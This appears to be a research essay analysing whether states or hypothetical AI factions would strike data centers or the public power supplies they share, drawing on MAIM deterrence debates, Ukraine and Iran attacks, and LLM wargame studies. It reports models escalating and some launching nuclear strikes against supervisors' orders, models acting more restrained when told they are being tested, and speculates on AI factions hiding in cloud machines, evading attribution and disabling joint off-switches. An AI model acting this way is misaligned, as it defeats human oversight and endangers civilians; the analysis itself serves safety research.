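Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is a form of preemption. A state sabotages a project because the project looks dangerous, so it doesn't need a surviving arsenal or proof of who attacked whom. They also think deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US grid with a cyberattack.

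Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that this process might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any such plan assumes states can monitor progress toward dangerous AI and interrupt it in time.

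Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having a rival sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that escalating sabotage would still slow a determined state and force it to spend money on protection.

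These replies address the comparison with nuclear deterrence better than the worry about escalation. Even if the attacker doesn't rely on retaliation, its victim can retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Five months after they wrote, the United States and Israel attacked targets across Iran, and Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, hitting Amazon's data centers among other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM in particular. That may be right, but it doesn't make an attack any safer for the state considering one.

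A state might attack despite the danger if it sees no other way to protect itself. *Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war most plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate its rivals.

The risk of escalation also affects which target an attacker chooses. The generals' nuclear warnings concern critical infrastructure, so an attack on the public grid is probably more likely to start a wider war than an attack on one company's data hall. In the invented example, the shared supply scored 0.88 and the hardened hall 0.3. If fear of escalation counted for about 3.9 units against attacking the supply, the hall would become the better target. A 1% chance of a war in which the attacker lost 390 units would be enough to do this. Making data centers an official critical infrastructure sector, as some propose, could extend the same warnings to the halls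 and reduce this difference.

MAIM's advice on fortification also benefits the public, perhaps by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden their largest data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. The aim is to keep the standoff stable, but leaving data centers exposed also gives an attacker less reason to target their power supply. They also recommend inspections, partly so that states can avoid sabotaging data centers that only run consumer services. None of this rules out attacks on power, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the proposal as including strikes on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs.

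### Shared dependence and capture

States at war seldom share a power grid, although the bombing of North Korea's power stations also cut off electricity to factories in China. Opposing states are more likely to depend on the same chip factories, which gives an attacker a reason to spare those factories but not its rival's power supply.

An attacker that hopes to use a rival's compute has a reason not to destroy it. This protects the data hall but puts the public that shares its power supply at greater risk, because cutting the power leaves the chips intact. In the invented example, the ordinary hall scored 3.0, far above the shared supply. But if destroying the hall meant an expected loss of more than 24 units from chips the attacker could otherwise have captured, the supply would become the better target.

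A state can rarely count on capturing a data center, because it would have to seize and hold the site. It might steal the models instead. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, one of MAIM's authors counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

Attackers don't always protect the access they have gained, though. Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, describes how Russian military intelligence had long had secret access to the networks of Ukraine's largest mobile operator, Kyivstar. In late 2023 it risked that access to knock the service offline. The company restored service within days, and any military benefit is unclear.

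### Outside powers and the law

Harming civilians can bring other countries into a conflict. According to Wilde, years of Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure strengthened Ukraine's resolve and drew a historic amount of Western technical help. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty bombing campaigns and concluded that coercion "hardly ever succeeds by raising costs and risks to civilians."

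Leaders keep trying coercion despite its poor record, partly because civilian targets are easier to reach. Pape's finding concerns attackers who want to change a government's mind. An attacker who wants to turn off chips doesn't need anyone to give in, so coercion's poor record is a weaker argument against cutting off a data center's power.

A country's backers can also restrain it. h.ua cites reports that the US government threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and to suspend a program for buying American weapons, unless Ukraine stopped hitting Russian energy sites. Russia had no comparable backer. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Answer to Trump’s Energy Ceasefire?* counted 76 Russian attacks on Ukrainian energy sites in a single week while the ceasefire proposal was under discussion.

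Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that under the laws of war, a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. An attacker in doubt must treat it as civilian. If soldiers and civilians share the building, the United States and Israel regard all of it as a military objective, while the ICRC says the attacker must still count the harm to its civilian parts.

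### Which restraints carry over to AI factions?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the ways groups of AI systems can fail into conflict, miscoordination and collusion. Two factions in conflict might both prefer to spare the power grid and still fail to coordinate on doing so. They might also collude, for example by agreeing to spare each other's compute during a shortage and leaving people without power.

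| Restraint | Effect on states | Effect on an AI faction |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation in kind | Weak in recent wars | Strong if its rival can find its compute, weak if it has copies in many places |
| Wider war | Strong between nuclear powers | Works mainly through a state ally |
| Shared dependence | Mostly limited to chip factories | Can include power, buildings, cloud providers and technicians |
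| Capture | Seldom practical | Strong, because captured chips can run the faction's own systems |
| Outside powers | Uneven | Strong while people control what the faction needs |
| Law | Limits some attacks | None, unless human allies insist on it |

An AI system that is indifferent to people gives civilian harm no weight, so w is zero in the earlier formula. Harm can still affect its choice if people retaliate. If each unit of harm, H, adds an expected retaliation cost of r, the attack costs C + rH. With the same numbers as before, a total expected retaliation cost of 3.9 units is again enough to make the hardened hall a better target than the shared supply. A 10% chance that people would shut down compute worth 39 units to the faction would add that much.

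This restraint depends on people knowing whom to blame and being able to act. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an attack by many AI systems with no clear operator may be impossible to attribute. If people would blame an accident or another faction, r could be close to zero, and the indifferent system would treat a town's power supply like any other equipment.

A faction also needs people to keep its hardware running. Meta's Llama 3 training run lasted 54 days. If every unexpected failure had disabled an eight-chip server and nobody had repaired it, a fifth of the chips would have been out of use by the end. At the same failure rate per server, nearly four-fifths would have been out of use after a year. This is a worst case, since restarting a machine fixes many failures. Still, a faction without capable robots would have a practical reason to keep technicians alive and willing to work, and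 technicians need electricity and water at home.

**Shared buildings.** Rival factions could rent machines from the same cloud company, or even in the same data hall. A strike improves the attacker's relative position only if it destroys a larger share of the rival's compute than of the attacker's own. If the two start out equal and the strike destroys 5% of the attacker's compute and 20% of the rival's, the attacker ends up with 19% more compute than the rival. If each loses 20%, the attacker has less compute and no advantage over the rival. The same is true of a regional blackout that hits both. Factions that spread their work across the same few providers would therefore gain little from physically attacking each other.

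An attacker would also have less destructive ways to deny a rival compute. According to Just Security, Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to its cloud in October 2025. The unit had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. Closing an account denies compute to one customer, while a missile would deny it to every customer in the building. A faction that controlled the software that assigns machines to jobs could also take its rival's machines for itself. Bystanders could still suffer if the faction took machines away from hospitals or banks too.

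A state or faction that doesn't control the provider may be unable to revoke access. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which would let several states disable a project together. A working switch would remove much of the reason to attack the power supply. But each state would have to trust that the others couldn't misuse it, and a faction would have a strong reason to disable the switch first.

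### How do current models choose in simulated wars?

In early experiments, language models tended to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national decision-makers. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

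In Drinkall's simulated crises, the models differed widely in how often they attacked purely civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Gemini-2.5 avoided civilian targets entirely in five-sixths of its simulations, while LLaMA-3.1 did so in only a third.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each could announce one action and take another.

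At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

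GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. The median of its peak escalation in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, the result fits the condition for a truce, because a player that expects few later rounds has little reason to hold back.

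GPT-5.2 tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets and avoid population centers, even under pressure, while Gemini threatened to attack cities. One of the games ended in all-out war because the accident rule escalated strikes that GPT-5.2 had ordered and called "strictly limited." A faction that wanted to spare the public could likewise cause a wider blackout than it intended.

Other study designs give less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on about 380,000 answers in which they advised a state on a single decision. In escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8% to 23% of the time, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of answers. Payne's players faced an opponent over many turns and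 could lose, which may explain much of the difference.

The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether a particular language's associations could strengthen restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

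The newest evidence is most relevant to how much weight models give to civilian harm. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The scenarios set each of five factors high or low: the chance of success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times.

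The average willingness was 20.7. Increasing the chance of success from low to high raised willingness by 1.14 standard deviations, while increasing the number of civilian victims lowered it by 0.81. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models. For most of the models, a high enough chance of success can therefore outweigh additional civilian harm.

Chupilkin then repeated the test with one added sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell to 7.3, and civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 models. The change came mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian victims rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. A model that looks restrained in a safety test may choose differently when it doesn't think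 it is being tested.

None of these experiments let the models choose between attacking a data hall and attacking its power supply, and none put the models' own compute at stake. The models played leaders of countries, so their choices may reflect what people have written about war more than what an AI faction would do to survive. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a faction would hold back under a deadline, and little reason to rely on threats to stop one.

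### Three kinds of AI conflict

The danger to bystanders depends on whether the rival's compute shares supplies with the public and whether the attacker also needs those supplies. The table assumes both factions are in the same position.

| Position of the factions | Rival shares supplies with the public? | Attacker needs the same supplies? | Likely cheapest way to deny compute |
|---|---|---|---|
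| Allied with states | Usually | Rarely | Cyber or physical attack |
| Hidden inside human infrastructure | Almost always | Usually | Revoking access or taking over machines |
| With their own factories and power | Rarely | Rarely | Attack on the halls or their dedicated supplies |

A faction with a government behind it can get missiles, air defense and priority for electricity. Its rival is usually on a different grid, so the rival can black out a region without losing any of its own compute. If the government cuts power to data centers last, the attacker has to black out almost everyone else before the chips stop. The main restraint is fear of a wider war, which has not stopped Russia from attacking Ukraine's grid.

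**AI factions hidden inside human infrastructure** run on ordinary cloud machines, perhaps without the owners' knowledge. They share power, buildings and technicians with each other and with the public, so a blackout would hurt the attacker too. It would also draw attention to factions that depend on going unnoticed, so fighting over accounts and software makes more sense for both sides.

People could be a greater danger to the power supply than the factions. A government that couldn't find every copy of a hidden system might order whole data centers to shut down, including the systems that banks and hospitals run there. If it no longer trusted data center operators to obey, it might cut the power to entire districts.

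AI factions that made their own chips and electricity would fight mostly over dedicated infrastructure, so attacks on compute would not affect most public supplies. But these factions would no longer need human workers or fear losing access to human power plants. One that was indifferent to people would have no reason to avoid harming those in its way, or to leave them fuel and water it could use itself. That danger could be greater than any power cut, but it wouldn't come from choosing to attack a rival's supplies instead of its data centers.

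Bystanders are most exposed to attacks on shared supplies when the factions are allied with states. The rival's compute then depends on the public grid, the attacker usually doesn't depend on that same grid, and both sides have weapons that can do lasting damage. This case is also the closest to the present, since governments already own missiles and the operators of most large data centers still want a grid connection.

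A contest between unequal factions could be worse. If one faction had its own factories and power while its rival still ran on ordinary cloud machines, the first could cut power to a whole region without losing any compute. It would have no technicians to protect and, if it were strong enough, would not need to fear a human response. The public would be safer if no faction became independent of shared power and human labor while its rivals still relied on them.
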